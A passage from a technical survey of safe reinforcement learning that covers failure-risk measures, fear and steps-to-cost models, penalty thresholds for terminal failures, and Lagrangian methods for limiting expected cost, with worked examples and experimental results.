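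If a wall replaces the goal in the example, an agent trying to move up from position 3 stays there. The even policy then has σ = 0.901, so about 10% of the surviving agents fail at each step in the long run. The steady policy has σ = 0.999, so about 0.1% fail. The scores of positions 1, 2 and 3, scaled so that the largest is 1, are 0.445, 0.802 and 1 under the even policy, and 0.892, 0.990 and 1 under the steady policy. Starting next to the failure rather than next to the wall reduces the chance of long-run survival by more than half under the even policy, but by only 11% under the steady policy.

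Jang and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any safe state to any other before it fails. The original example breaks this assumption because the agent never leaves the goal. In that example, σ is 1 under both policies, and the scores are the chances of reaching the goal, 1 − ρ.

To learn the scores from data, the method trains a network ψ(s, a) that scores each state-action pair. The loss is the average of (ψ(s′, a′) − σψ(s, a))² over recorded steps, with ψ(s′, a′) set to 0 after a failure. An extra term keeps the largest score near 1, because otherwise a network that scored every pair 0 would have zero loss. The method needs no discount factor, so it avoids the distortion that discounting causes in a learned risk.

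Jang and colleagues report a better balance between reward and safety than they got with Ganai and colleagues' method in four simulated tasks, including one where the four-legged Ant carries a ball on its back. They evaluated each method on 60 episodes per task. They also tested the scores on a real robot arm that pours almonds from a bowl into a pan. The score fell when the arm had a weak grip, before any almonds spilled. But choosing the highest-scoring of 50 candidate actions worked less well than choosing the tenth highest. They attribute this to high scores for actions unlike those in the data. The method also needs examples of failure, and for the almond task they recorded 203 failed attempts alongside 150 successful ones.

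The expected time to failure is another measure for continuing tasks. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the agent a safety reward of 1 for each safe step and −1/(1 − γ) at failure, and derives a lower limit on the expected time T from the learned value Q:

E[T] ≥ log((1 − (1 − γ)Q)/2) / log γ

For example, γ = 0.99 and Q = 50 imply an expected time of at least 138 steps. But the expected time can be long even when many episodes fail early. If half the episodes fail on the first step and the rest on step 1,999, the expected time is 1,000 steps.

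### Distance and the fear radius

Unlike these measures, the distance to the unsafe set doesn't require probabilities. It is the smallest number of steps in which the agent could reach an unsafe state. This distance is often easy to obtain, since a map or a range sensor may provide a good substitute, but it is the same under both policies in the example.

| Position | Distance to failure | Risk, steady policy | Risk, even policy | Risk within 3 steps, steady | Risk within 3 steps, even |
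|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11.1% | 75% | 10.9% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.22% | 50% | 1% | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.122% | 25% | 0.1% | 12.5% |

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) introduced an early learning-based method that uses distance from the unsafe region. It works with deep Q-networks (DQNs), which are neural networks that estimate action values. Once a DQN agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, examples of it disappear from the recent data. The network then loses what it learned from them, and the agent repeats the mistake.

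The remedy is a second network, the fear model F(s), which learns to recognise dangerous states. Whenever the agent reaches a catastrophe, the method stores the last k states before it as dangerous, where k is called the fear radius, and the earlier ones as safe. The fear model trains on equal numbers of dangerous states, labelled 1, and safe states, labelled 0. The stored dangerous states remain available throughout training. When the DQN updates its action values, the method subtracts κF(s′) from the target, where κ is a fixed weight called the fear factor.

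They tested this on a simple game in which a player earns more for standing higher on a hill but falls off if it goes too far. An ordinary DQN learned to stop in time, but then drifted into always climbing and kept falling off periodically. With a fear radius of 5, every agent stopped falling within 14 runs. Replaying catastrophes more often to the ordinary DQN did not help, which suggests that the labels on the preceding states mattered.

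A radius of 5 was too short for Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In the unsuccessful runs, the fear model predicted danger only in the last five moves before a failure, when it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues then used a radius of 20. In the more successful runs, the model often gave intermediate values between 0.1 and 0.5, which the researchers suspect helped the agent learn.

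If the radius is large, the fear model also penalises states that a good policy has to visit. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1 and an accurate fear model, the average reward per step falls by at most κε, where ε is how often the best policy enters the danger zone. With κ = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.01 per step.

The output of the fear model is also not a probability of failure, although it lies between 0 and 1. Suppose only 1% of visited states come shortly before a catastrophe. Training on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states multiplies the odds of danger by 99, so a state with a true probability of 1% gets an output of about 50%. This matters little for a penalty with an adjustable weight, but a designer could not compare the output with a 5% limit on the probability of failure.

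### The steps-to-cost model

The fear radius only classifies each state as dangerous or safe, while a distribution over the number of steps to failure keeps more information. From position 2 under the even policy, the agent fails on step 2 with probability 25%, on step 4 with probability 12.5%, and so on, and it never fails with probability 50%. The risk within m steps is the sum of the failure probabilities up to step m, and the total risk is the sum over all steps. The distance is the smallest number of steps in which the agent can fail.

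Kaustubh Mani and colleagues use such a distribution in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*. They are concerned that heavy penalties early in training can make an agent too cautious. An agent that learns to treat everything as dangerous stops exploring, so it never learns otherwise.

Mani and colleagues demonstrate this on Island Navigation, using four layouts with different water cells, starts and goals so that the agent could not memorise a route. A DQN agent that received an image of the grid learned to avoid the water by moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the limit of 100 steps. Its action values were low everywhere. When they added each cell's distance to the nearest water as an input, the agent gave low values to cells beside the water and higher values to cells three steps away, and it learned to reach the goal. The agent was given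 the true distance, so the demonstration shows that the information is useful but not that an agent can learn it.

The learned version is a network called the steps-to-cost model, which takes a state s and returns probabilities S₁(s), …, S_H(s) that sum to 1. For k < H, S_k(s) is the probability that the agent reaches an unsafe state in exactly k steps. The last entry, S_H(s), is the probability that it stays safe throughout the horizon of H steps.

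The labels come from finished episodes. If a walker falls on the fifth step, the five states before the fall get the labels 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If nothing unsafe happens in an episode, every state in it gets the label H. For tasks that continue after a violation, *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) describes the calculation as a backward pass through the episode that counts the steps to the next violation. In a ten-step episode with violations at steps 3 and 7, counting from 0, the labels are 3, 2, 1, 0, 3, 2, 1, 0, H and H.

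For a state with label δ, the loss is the negative log-likelihood:

L = −log S_δ(s)

The loss is 1.61 if the model gave a probability of 0.2 to the number of steps that actually passed, and 0.69 if it gave 0.5. The average loss is lowest when the outputs match the frequencies in the data. For position 2 and a horizon of 5, a well-trained model would return 25% for two steps, 12.5% for four and 62.5% for the last entry under the even policy. Under the steady policy it would return 1%, 0.18% and 98.8%. The outputs therefore differ between the two policies, while the distance is the same under both.

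Time limits count as safe endings here, so a walker that is already stumbling when the time runs out also gets the label H.

The policy then receives the original state and the model's output together:

input to the policy = (s, S(s))

The rest of the training algorithm stays the same, including the reward, the cost and the budget. The method works for both ways of encoding unsafe states. With terminal failures, the labels are the number of steps to the end of the episode, and in a CMDP they are the number of steps to the next cost. The model groups neighbouring step counts to keep the input small. In the Safety Gym tasks, it used a horizon of 80 steps in groups of four, which adds 20 numbers to the input.

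The model learns from a store of recent episodes, some from older versions of the policy, and new episodes replace the oldest as the store fills up. Mani and colleagues chose this because the current policy alone produces too little data to cover the states, while very old data no longer reflects how the agent behaves. The model's output is therefore an average over recent policies, which is useful as an input but is not the exact risk of the current policy.

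### Results and ablations

Most of the experiments add the model to existing constrained algorithms, such as Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits each policy update to keep the expected cost within budget. In AdroitHandPen, a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom turns a pen to a target orientation, and dropping the pen is a terminal failure. In SafeMetaDrive, a car must avoid traffic. PointGoal1 and PointButton1 are Safety Gym tasks with a cost budget of 10 per episode.

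| Task | Measure | CPO | CPO with the model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdroitHandPen | Failures during training | 6,667 | 4,797 | −28% |
| AdroitHandPen | Final return | 4,154 | 7,176 | +73% |
| SafeMetaDrive | Total cost during training | 2,715 | 1,997 | −26% |
| SafeMetaDrive | Final success rate | 8.8% | 47% | +434% |
| PointGoal1 | Cost per 100 steps of training | 1.61 | 1.49 | −7% |
| PointGoal1 | Final return | 6.25 | 11.63 | +86% |
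| PointButton1 | Cost per 100 steps of training | 1.64 | 1.53 | −7% |
| PointButton1 | Final return | 0.91 | 2.21 | +143% |

The pen task has the clearest safety results. Across five training runs, failures were 6,667 ± 363 without the model and 4,797 ± 931 with it. These ranges do not overlap, although those for the return overlap slightly. With three other algorithms, failures fell by 20% to 31%. But the hand still dropped the pen thousands of times, so this method alone is not enough to train a machine that must not fail. In the two Safety Gym tasks, the agent mainly improved its task performance, and its cost fell only slightly.

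Mani and colleagues also trained CPO on PointGoal1 with camera images instead of range readings. The final return rose from 2.54 to 8.13 with colour images and from 3.78 to 9.44 with depth images. They report cost reductions of about 20% for range readings, 27% for depth and 30% for colour, but the cost rates fell by 7%, 13% and 15%. The reported figures match the reduction in cost above 1.0 per 100 steps, the rate that a budget of 10 allows over a 1,000-step episode. Measuring the excess is reasonable, but it makes the effect look at least about twice as large.

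The ablations, which changed one part of the method at a time, help explain the gains. Replacing the distribution with a single number, the current policy's estimated likelihood of entering an unsafe state, brought no improvement. CPO already learns an estimate of future cost, so this number added no new information. A distribution trained only on the current policy's episodes helped, but less than one also trained on episodes from recent policies. In SafeMetaDrive, smaller groups of steps worked better, and a longer horizon helped up to about 50 steps.

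A model trained on PointButton1 also helped CPO learn PointGoal1 faster, even when Mani and colleagues did not train it further. A model trained from scratch on PointGoal1 did better in the end, because the two tasks have different hazards. The transferred model also worked with other cost budgets, which makes sense because the number of steps to the next violation does not depend on how many violations the designer allows.

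A test with recorded traffic gave less consistent results. Keswani and Bhattacharyya added the model to five algorithms and trained each on scenarios from two driving datasets, Waymo and NuPlan. The average cost fell in seven of the ten comparisons and the success rate rose in six, but both improved in only four. On Waymo, the success rate of PPO-Lagrangian rose from 81% to 90% and its cost fell from 2.03 to 1.54. On NuPlan, the success rate of OnCRPO dropped from 92% to 74% and its cost rose from 1.56 to 3.52.

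CPO, which had gained a lot in the original experiments, became more cautious. Its cost fell on both datasets, but so did its success rate, from 88% to 82% on Waymo and from 79% to 78% on NuPlan. A designer therefore can't assume that the extra input will help a particular algorithm on a new task. The extra input did make CPO much less sensitive to noise in the range readings. On Waymo, small amounts of noise raised the cost of ordinary CPO from about 2 to more than 10, while the cost of CPO with the model stayed below 3.

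### Long paths to failure

Mani and colleagues acknowledge that their model misses dangers that lie far ahead. In their example, an agent at the start of a long one-way track to an unsafe state is certain to fail, but the model labels the starting state safe because the failure is many steps away. With a track of 200 steps and a horizon of 80, the first 120 states would get the same label as a state with no danger.

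The probability of ever failing is 1 along the whole track. An agent can learn this through the Bellman equation if it does not discount the risk, but the information has to spread backwards from the unsafe state.

Mani and colleagues consider such cases atypical of robots and other physical agents. They are probably right about falls and collisions, but a robot that has driven too far from its charger is one such case.

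## Setting the penalty for terminal failure

The simplest way to handle terminal failure is to subtract a penalty from the reward when it happens and train the agent as usual. The agent still maximises a single reward, so any reinforcement learning algorithm will do, and the designer has only one number to choose. If the penalty is too small, the best policy may be to fail deliberately, because the rewards collected along the way outweigh the penalty. If it is too large, the agent may learn slowly or stop exploring.

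### A bound from the time to failure

Thomas and colleagues derive a sufficient penalty by comparing the best outcome of an unsafe action with the worst outcome of staying safe. In their model, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there forever and receives a reward of −C at every step. All other rewards lie between r_min and r_max, transitions are deterministic, and an unsafe action leads to failure within H steps.

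After an unsafe action, the agent can at best earn r_max for H steps and −C from then on:

best unsafe return = [r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ)

An agent that stays safe earns at least r_min at every step:

worst safe return = r_min / (1 − γ)

The penalty is large enough if the safe return is higher even in this comparison. Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and rearranging gives:

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

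Every safe action then has a higher optimal value than every unsafe one, so the best policy never leaves the safe states. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 1/γᴴ − 1:

| γ | H | C must exceed | Equivalent one-off penalty, C/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 37,648 | about 376,000 |

A program that ends the episode needs the value in the last column, because it must apply the whole discounted sum at once. The agent in the model instead receives the penalty C at every step forever. A designer who used 0.106 as a one-off penalty with γ = 0.99 would set it 100 times too low.

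The last row shows the effect of discounting. With γ = 0.9, a penalty 100 steps away shrinks by a factor of almost 38,000. Agents that discount heavily therefore need very large penalties for failures that develop slowly.

For the car travelling at speed 10, a crash follows within 9 moves once it is unavoidable. Counting the move that makes it unavoidable gives H = 10. The paper defines H from the irrecoverable state, but its proof counts from the action that leads there. If the longest time from an irrecoverable state to failure is 10 steps, the exponent should be 11, and C must exceed 0.117 instead of 0.106. The difference does not matter if the designer slightly overestimates H.

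Adding a constant to every reward lowers the required C by the same amount. With H = 10, γ = 0.99 and rewards between 1 and 2, the bound is −0.89, so ending the episode deters failure without a penalty. With rewards between −1 and 0, the bound rises to 1.106, because failing lets the agent avoid further negative rewards.

### Rewards that make failure attractive

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, derive a threshold for a one-off penalty P. They also assume deterministic transitions and a longest time T from an irrecoverable state to failure. Their result uses the viable set, which contains all states from which some policy can avoid failure for ever. In discrete time, the penalty is sufficient if it exceeds:

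P* = [R_doomed (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay)/γ − V_worst] / γᵀ

- R_doomed is the highest reward available outside the viable set.
- R_leave is the highest reward for an action that does not lead to a viable state.
- R_stay is the lowest reward for an action that does.
- V_worst is the lowest value of any viable state when the agent may use only safe policies.

For the car with rewards between 0 and 1, T = 9, γ = 0.99 and V_worst = 0, the threshold is 11.6, compared with 10.6 from the first bound. It is higher by 1 because the agent in this version can earn one more reward in the failure state itself.

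The main advantage of this version is that it uses V_worst. If every viable state had a value of at least 8, a penalty of 2.8 would be enough. But the designer rarely knows V_worst, because it depends on the dynamics and the best safe policy. Massiani and colleagues accept that the threshold is often impossible to compute and use it mainly as a guide to reward design.

They also prove that, above the threshold, every optimal policy for the penalised task is optimal among the policies that never fail. Raising the penalty further has no effect from a viable state, because the best policy never incurs it.

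In one of their examples, a robot has to cross a shelf, which takes 5 units of time. It receives a reward of −1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end. If it goes off the near edge instead, it receives +1 per unit of time while falling, then a penalty when it hits the floor. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 2.72 per unit of time. For crossing to be the better choice, the penalty has to exceed 4.4 if the fall lasts 1 unit, and 295 if it lasts 5. If the designer ends the episode at the edge, a penalty of 1 is enough. It is therefore better to penalise the first sign of an inevitable failure than its final consequence.

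The penalty needed depends heavily on the reward, as a simulated satellite shows. The satellite's task is to hold a given distance from the planet, and it fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When the reward is 1 at rest at that distance and 0 everywhere else, any penalty above zero is enough. When the reward is 1 anywhere near that distance, regardless of speed, the penalty has to be 111, because the satellite can earn rewards while moving too fast to avoid failure. When the reward instead decreases with high speed and thrust, the penalty has to be 136, because some safe states then give low rewards.

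These figures are for γ = 0.6, an unusually low discount factor. In general, the only rewards that raise the threshold are positive ones in doomed states and negative ones in viable states. But a designer often does not know which states are doomed.

### When actions have random results

In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random transitions, in which the agent should avoid any action after which even the safest policy fails with probability p or more. They assume that such an action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q, and their threshold for the penalty C has qγᴴ − p as its divisor. But they also note that q cannot exceed p, which makes the divisor negative. Dividing by it reverses the inequality, and no positive penalty then satisfies it for rewards between 0 and 1.

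Because of discounting, a larger penalty P for failure can favor the action that is more likely to fail. Suppose one action has a 9.9% chance of immediate failure and another has a 10% chance of failure after 10 steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the expected discounted penalty is 0.099P for the first and 0.090P for the second, so raising P increases the second action's advantage.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, avoid this by using undiscounted returns in tasks that always end. They also change the aim: a safe policy is one with the lowest achievable probability of failure from every state. Their "Minmax penalty" sets the reward for entering an unsafe state just below:

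min{r_min, (r_min − r_max) × D/K}

The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps before the episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that eventually end it. The controllability K measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. Each pair of policies has a largest difference, across starting states, in the probability of ending safely. K is the smallest of these largest differences over all pairs.

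A riskier policy can gain at most (r_max − r_min) × D in other rewards. From some state, it also raises the probability of failure by at least K, so it loses at least K times the penalty in expectation. If the penalty exceeds (r_max − r_min) × D/K, the extra risk is never worthwhile.

Taken literally, the definition of K makes K zero and the penalty infinite in almost any realistic environment, because two routes around the same hazard may be equally safe, and their difference in safety is then zero. The argument still works if K ignores pairs of equally safe policies, which is effectively how the paper treats its own example.

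*The Oversight Game* (2025) gives a similar bound for an AI agent that can act alone or ask a human first. The penalty grows as 1/η, where η is the smallest probability of a violation under any unsafe policy. For the penalty to be finite, the agent must not have access to policies that are, for example, unsafe only once in a billion episodes.

### Testing the claim that smaller penalties are unsafe

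Nangue Tasse and colleagues state that their threshold is exact. According to their theorem, a reward below it makes the best policy safe and a reward above it makes the best policy unsafe, "for all" reward functions, but their own example disproves the claim about rewards above the threshold.

The example is a chain with a start, an unsafe state, a middle state and a goal. Action 1 leads from the start to the middle state with probability 1 − p and to the unsafe state with probability p. Action 2 has these probabilities reversed. From the middle state, the agent reaches the goal with probability 1 − p at each step and otherwise stays where it is. Entering the unsafe state gives a reward of R, and every other move gives −1.

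With p = 0.25, an agent that gets to the middle state expects a total of −1 − 1/0.75 = −2.33. The two actions therefore have these values at the start:

Action 1: 0.75 × (−2.33) + 0.25R

Action 2: 0.25 × (−2.33) + 0.75R

Action 1, the safer one, is better whenever R is below −2.33. The formula instead gives a threshold of −1 × 2/0.5 = −4, because the longest expected episode is D = 2 steps, the controllability is K = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and rewards range from −1 to 0, where 0 is the reward after the episode ends.

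With a reward of −3, action 1 is worth −2.5 and action 2 is worth −2.83, so the best policy is safe. The theorem implies that it is unsafe, because −3 is above this threshold. The formula gives a sufficient penalty, but not always the smallest one. It is exact when p = 0, where both calculations give −2. At p = 0.49 it gives −100, although anything below −2.96 would be enough.

### SMBPO

Even with a large enough penalty, an ordinary agent learns which actions lead to failure only by failing. Thomas and colleagues reduce the number of real falls by letting the agent practise in a learned model of its environment. Their algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), repeats the following steps:

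1. The agent acts for one episode and stores what happened.
2. Several neural networks learn to predict the next state and reward from the stored data.
3. The algorithm takes the lowest and highest rewards seen so far and updates C with the bound.
4. Starting from stored states, the agent imagines 10 steps ahead, with a randomly chosen network predicting each step.
5. The agent updates its action values and policy on a mixture of 10% real and 90% imagined steps. An unsafe state has the fixed value −C/(1 − γ).

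The designer supplies a test for unsafe states, so the agent can identify an imagined fall even if it has never fallen.

A more pessimistic agent has a safety guarantee. Its model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and the agent assumes the worst of them. If some action has a value of at least r_min/(1 − γ) under that assumption, the action with the highest value is safe. This guarantee does not apply to the tested program, which uses the average prediction because assuming the worst seemed to make the agent too cautious to explore.

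Thomas and colleagues trained SMBPO five times on each of the Hopper, Cheetah, Ant and Humanoid tasks, without alive bonuses. It achieved similar or better returns than four safe methods that do not learn a model, with a fraction of their failures. This comparison favours SMBPO, since an agent that learns from imagined data needs fewer real steps and so has fewer chances to fall. A comparison with the same algorithm at C = 0 is more informative, and that version learned about as quickly but failed more often.

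They also fixed C by hand at several values. Larger values led to substantially fewer failures, but the return rose more slowly. A single training run took up to 72 hours on one graphics processor.

### Letting the agent find its own penalty

D and K are hard to estimate because they depend on every policy the agent might follow. The practical version of *ROSARL* instead tracks the highest and lowest state values the agent has estimated so far, V_max and V_min. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, it receives either V_min − V_max or the lowest ordinary reward, whichever is lower. This amounts to assuming K = 1. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, presents the same rule and stresses that it adds no settings to tune.

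The penalty starts near zero and grows as the agent fails. In a state where failure is almost certain, the value approaches the penalty, which lowers V_min and makes the next penalty larger. The update rule does not limit this growth if V_max is above zero, but the growth slows once the agent stops visiting such states.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the rule in a small grid with a lava cell, a wall and a goal. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step, and with probability 0.25 a random action replaced its choice. They averaged results over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes each. Among fixed penalties between 0 and 5, small ones produced policies that often ended in the lava, while large ones slowed learning. The automatic penalty gave a good balance between avoiding the lava and learning quickly. It also grew when they raised the probability of a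 random action to 0.5, but failures still became more common because the agent started next to the lava.

Their harder test, PointGoal1-Hard, changes the Safety Gym task so that touching a hazard ends the episode with a reward of −1. They added the automatic penalty to TRPO, a standard algorithm that limits the size of each policy change. They compared it with ordinary TRPO, a version of TRPO with an adjustable weight on cost, and CPO, the last two with a cost budget of zero. These three agents learned to collect reward quickly on short, risky routes and kept a high failure rate. Over 10 runs, the automatic penalty greatly reduced failures, but the return was also lower. In a simpler task with one large pillar, random actions had little effect on the failure rate or the return.

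The rule works less well when hazards do not end the episode, a case the theory does not cover. In the original PointGoal1 task, the agent was still safer than the others during training, but it struggled to reach goals while staying safe.

### Why larger penalties slow learning

The theory allows any penalty above the threshold, but it assumes exact values for every state. A neural network estimates the values of similar states together, so a very low value for a doomed state also affects the estimates for safe states nearby. If the penalty is 10,000, an error of 1% is 100, which can hide the difference in task reward between two safe actions. Massiani and colleagues therefore expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, but leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety with neural networks.

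Terminal failures can also stop an agent from learning. In preliminary runs for *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a simulated robot arm had to reach a target between pillars. When collisions ended the episode, the agent without an extra reward for keeping away from the pillars ended up colliding in 100% of training episodes. In the final experiments, the arm could pass through the pillars but received a penalty for each step it spent in them.

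### Favouring states with many safe actions

An optimal policy that never fails may still pass right beside the unsafe states, because a small detour would reduce its reward and the penalty applies only if the agent enters them. A disturbance can then push the agent into an unsafe state. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) shows that adding an entropy bonus to the reward, a common technique, makes the agent keep its distance.

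The addition is an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for choosing its actions at random. Soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm underlying SMBPO, uses it to improve exploration. With a penalty p for failure, the agent maximises:

E[Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ + α × entropyₜ)] − p × (discounted risk)

The temperature α sets the weight of the entropy bonus. Entropy is highest when all available actions are equally likely, and then equals the logarithm of their number. An agent with four safe actions can have an entropy of up to ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Beside a cliff, where one of the four actions would be fatal, a safe agent can have at most ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The maximum bonus for each step along the edge is therefore about 0.29α lower. The effect spreads to cells further away, because moving towards the cliff reduces the agent's future choices.

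The policy that maximises this objective gives every action, including fatal ones, a nonzero probability. A large enough finite penalty reduces the probability of each unsafe action below any chosen level, but not to zero. The penalty required grows with the temperature, α. For an unsafe action to be 1,000 times less likely than a safe one, their values must differ by 6.9 when α = 1 and by 27.6 when α = 4. After training, the designer can remove the randomness by always using the most likely action. The resulting policy is safe if the penalty exceeds some finite threshold.

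Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues tested such policies on two tasks. In the first, a pendulum earns more reward for leaning close to 40°, but its motor is too weak to hold it there, and it fails at 90°. The second task is the Hopper. They trained each agent 25 times without disturbances, then added random noise to its actions and measured how often it avoided failure in 100 episodes.

| Task | Temperature α | No noise | Moderate noise | Strong noise |
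|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.1 | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| Pendulum | 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 42% |
| Pendulum | 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Hopper | 0.1 | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| Hopper | 0.8 | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| Hopper | 1.0 | 89% | 83% | 48% |

(The moderate and strong noise had maximum sizes of 1 and 2 for the pendulum, and 0.5 and 1 for the Hopper. The strong noise was as large as the strongest action in each task.)

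The improvement is large, especially as the agents trained without noise. But they did the task less well. The pendulum stayed closer to upright, the Hopper moved more slowly, and some Hopper agents learned to stand still. The Hopper results also varied a great deal between training runs. In a grid with a cliff, a high enough temperature made the most likely path end in a corner away from the cliff, so the agent never reached the target. The paper proves that the penalty can approximate a safety constraint, but its argument that more safe actions lead to robustness is informal, and its evidence for robustness to noise comes from experiments.

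### Learning from one bit

Some agents have no reward to which a designer could add a penalty. In contrastive reinforcement learning, the agent is given a goal and learns from the states it has reached. A network scores each combination of state, action and goal, with a high score if the agent later reached that goal and a low score if the goal was taken from another episode. The agent then picks actions with high scores for its goal.

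Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) found in *Arrive and Survive* that this method overrates dangerous actions. It samples a future state from the steps before a failure without accounting for how few steps there are. Suppose one action leads to a fall after 10 steps and another leads to 500 steps of walking. If both paths pass through the goal, the method may treat the two actions as equally good.

The missing quantity is what they call survival mass. If L steps remain before failure, it is:

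Z = 1 − γᴸ

Z is 1 minus the discounted risk, so distant failures barely lower it. With γ = 0.99, Z is 0.096 for the first action and 0.993 for the second.

Safe-CRL makes two corrections. It weights each training example by Z, so that short episodes count for less. It also trains a small network to predict the average Z for each state and action, and adds log Z to the action's score. In the example, this lowers the first action's score by 2.35 and the second's by less than 0.01. The network learns from a yes-or-no label that records whether the agent was still going after a randomly chosen number of steps. The mathematics sets the weight on log Z to 1, so there is no penalty to tune.

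Li and colleagues compared Safe-CRL with the uncorrected method on 12 simulated tasks, with five training runs each and a limit of 1,000 steps per episode. They made the walking tasks harder by making the ground slippery and weakening the humanoid's motors. The table gives results for four of the tasks, with the uncorrected method first in each cell.

| Task | Steps at the goal | Steps before failure or time limit | Episodes that reached the goal |
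|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 1.94 → 1.98 | 555 → 632 | 82% → 83% |
| Ant Goal | 277 → 684 | 422 → 911 | 87% → 81% |
| Humanoid Goal | 22 → 266 | 146 → 386 | 61% → 79% |
| Humanoid Big Pitfall | 8 → 474 | 112 → 647 | 31% → 67% |

Survival time and time at the goal rose on all 12 tasks, although fewer episodes reached the goal on five of them. Most of the gain came from adding log Z. In a smaller test on Humanoid Goal, adding log Z alone raised the time at the goal from 14 to 289 steps, while weighting the examples alone raised it to 28. Training took 2.8% longer.

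These agents still fail often. On Humanoid Goal, they survived an average of 386 out of 1,000 steps, so at least 61% of episodes ended in a fall. Survival raises the corrected score only because a fallen robot cannot stay at its goal, so a risky action can still score highest if it makes the goal much more likely. Raising the weight on log Z to 5 generally increased survival, but its effect on reaching goals varied between tasks.

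### Why a penalty cannot set the failure rate

A large enough penalty leads to the safest available policy, however low its return. That is appropriate if some policy never fails. If every policy carries some risk, a designer may prefer to limit the probability of failure to, say, 5%, and a fixed penalty is poorly suited to enforcing such a limit.

Massiani and colleagues explain why. For any fixed penalty, some deterministic policy is optimal. As the penalty rises, the best policy switches abruptly from one deterministic policy to another, and the failure rate jumps with it. In the slippery grid, for example, the agent either always attempts the crossing or never does. The coin-flipping policy that meets a 5% limit is optimal only at the exact penalty where crossing and staying have equal value. Always crossing is just as good at that penalty, so the agent has no reason to prefer the policy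 that meets the limit.

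## Training under a limit on expected cost

Since no fixed penalty can hold the failure rate at a chosen level, algorithms for CMDPs either adjust the penalty during training or build the limit into each policy update. The difficulty arises even in a problem with a single decision. Suppose the safe action returns 1 and never fails, the risky action returns 3 but fails with probability 0.2, and the designer allows a failure probability of at most 0.1.

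### One decision, two actions

If the agent takes the risky action with probability p, then:

return = 1 + 2p

risk = 0.2p

The limit allows p up to 0.5. The best policy therefore flips a fair coin and returns 2 on average, while the best deterministic policy within the limit returns only 1.

A penalty of λ for failing lowers the value of the risky action to 3 − 0.2λ. At λ = 9 this is 1.2, so the agent always takes the risky action. At λ = 11 it is 0.8, so the agent always takes the safe one. At λ = 10 both actions are worth 1, so the coin flip is optimal, but so is every other mixture, including the policy that always takes the risky action.

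Even in larger problems, if there is one constraint, a fixed starting state and the same discount factor for return and cost, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, where it chooses between two actions. Geibel and Wysotzki cite this result from Feinberg and Shwartz.

### The multiplier as a price

The Lagrangian combines return and cost in one objective, with the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 as the weight on cost:

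L(π, λ) = return(π) − λ × (cost(π) − d)

In the example, the cost is the risk (by Proposition 4.1) and d = 0.1. Let D(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy can reach for a given λ. Always taking the safe action gives L = 1 + 0.1λ, and always taking the risky one gives L = 3 − 0.1λ. D(λ) is the larger of the two, so D(5) = 2.5, D(10) = 2 and D(15) = 2.5.

D(λ) is never below the best return within the budget. For a policy that meets the budget, cost(π) − d is zero or negative, so subtracting λ times this amount from the policy's return cannot lower it. The dual problem is to find the λ with the lowest D(λ). In this example, the minimum is at λ = 10, and D(10) = 2 equals the return of the coin flip.

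The duality gap is the difference between the lowest D(λ) and the best return within the cost limit. It is zero in this example, but only because the agent can randomise. If the agent is restricted to deterministic policies, the best return within the limit is 1 while the lowest D(λ) is still 2, so the gap is 1.

The multiplier λ also measures how much return the agent gains per unit of additional risk allowed. Raising the limit from 0.10 to 0.11 lets the agent take the risky action 55% of the time, which increases its return by 0.1 to 2.1. This is a gain of 10 per unit of risk, which equals λ.

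### Geibel and Wysotzki's weighting algorithm

Geibel and Wysotzki search for a good weight but consider only deterministic policies, for the sake of efficiency and predictable behaviour. They put the weight on the return instead of the risk:

V_ξ(s) = ξV(s) − ρ(s)

If the discount factors are equal, this objective has the same optimal policies as one that gives a penalty of 1/ξ for failure. When ξ = 0, the objective depends only on the risk.

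The agent keeps separate estimates of the return and the risk for each state and action. After moving from s to s′ with reward r and failure signal c, it updates both:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a\*)]

ρ(s, a) ← (1 − α)ρ(s, a) + α[c + ρ(s′, a\*)]

Here α is the learning rate and a\* is the action in s′ with the highest ξQ − ρ. If two actions tie, the agent prefers the one with the higher Q. Both updates use the same a\*, so the two estimates describe the same policy. The search for ξ then goes as follows:

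1. Set ξ = 0 and learn the policy with the lowest risk. If even this policy exceeds the limit, no policy can meet it.
2. Raise ξ by a small amount and continue learning from the current estimates until the policy settles.
3. Repeat until the risk of some state rises above the limit, and keep the last policy that met it.

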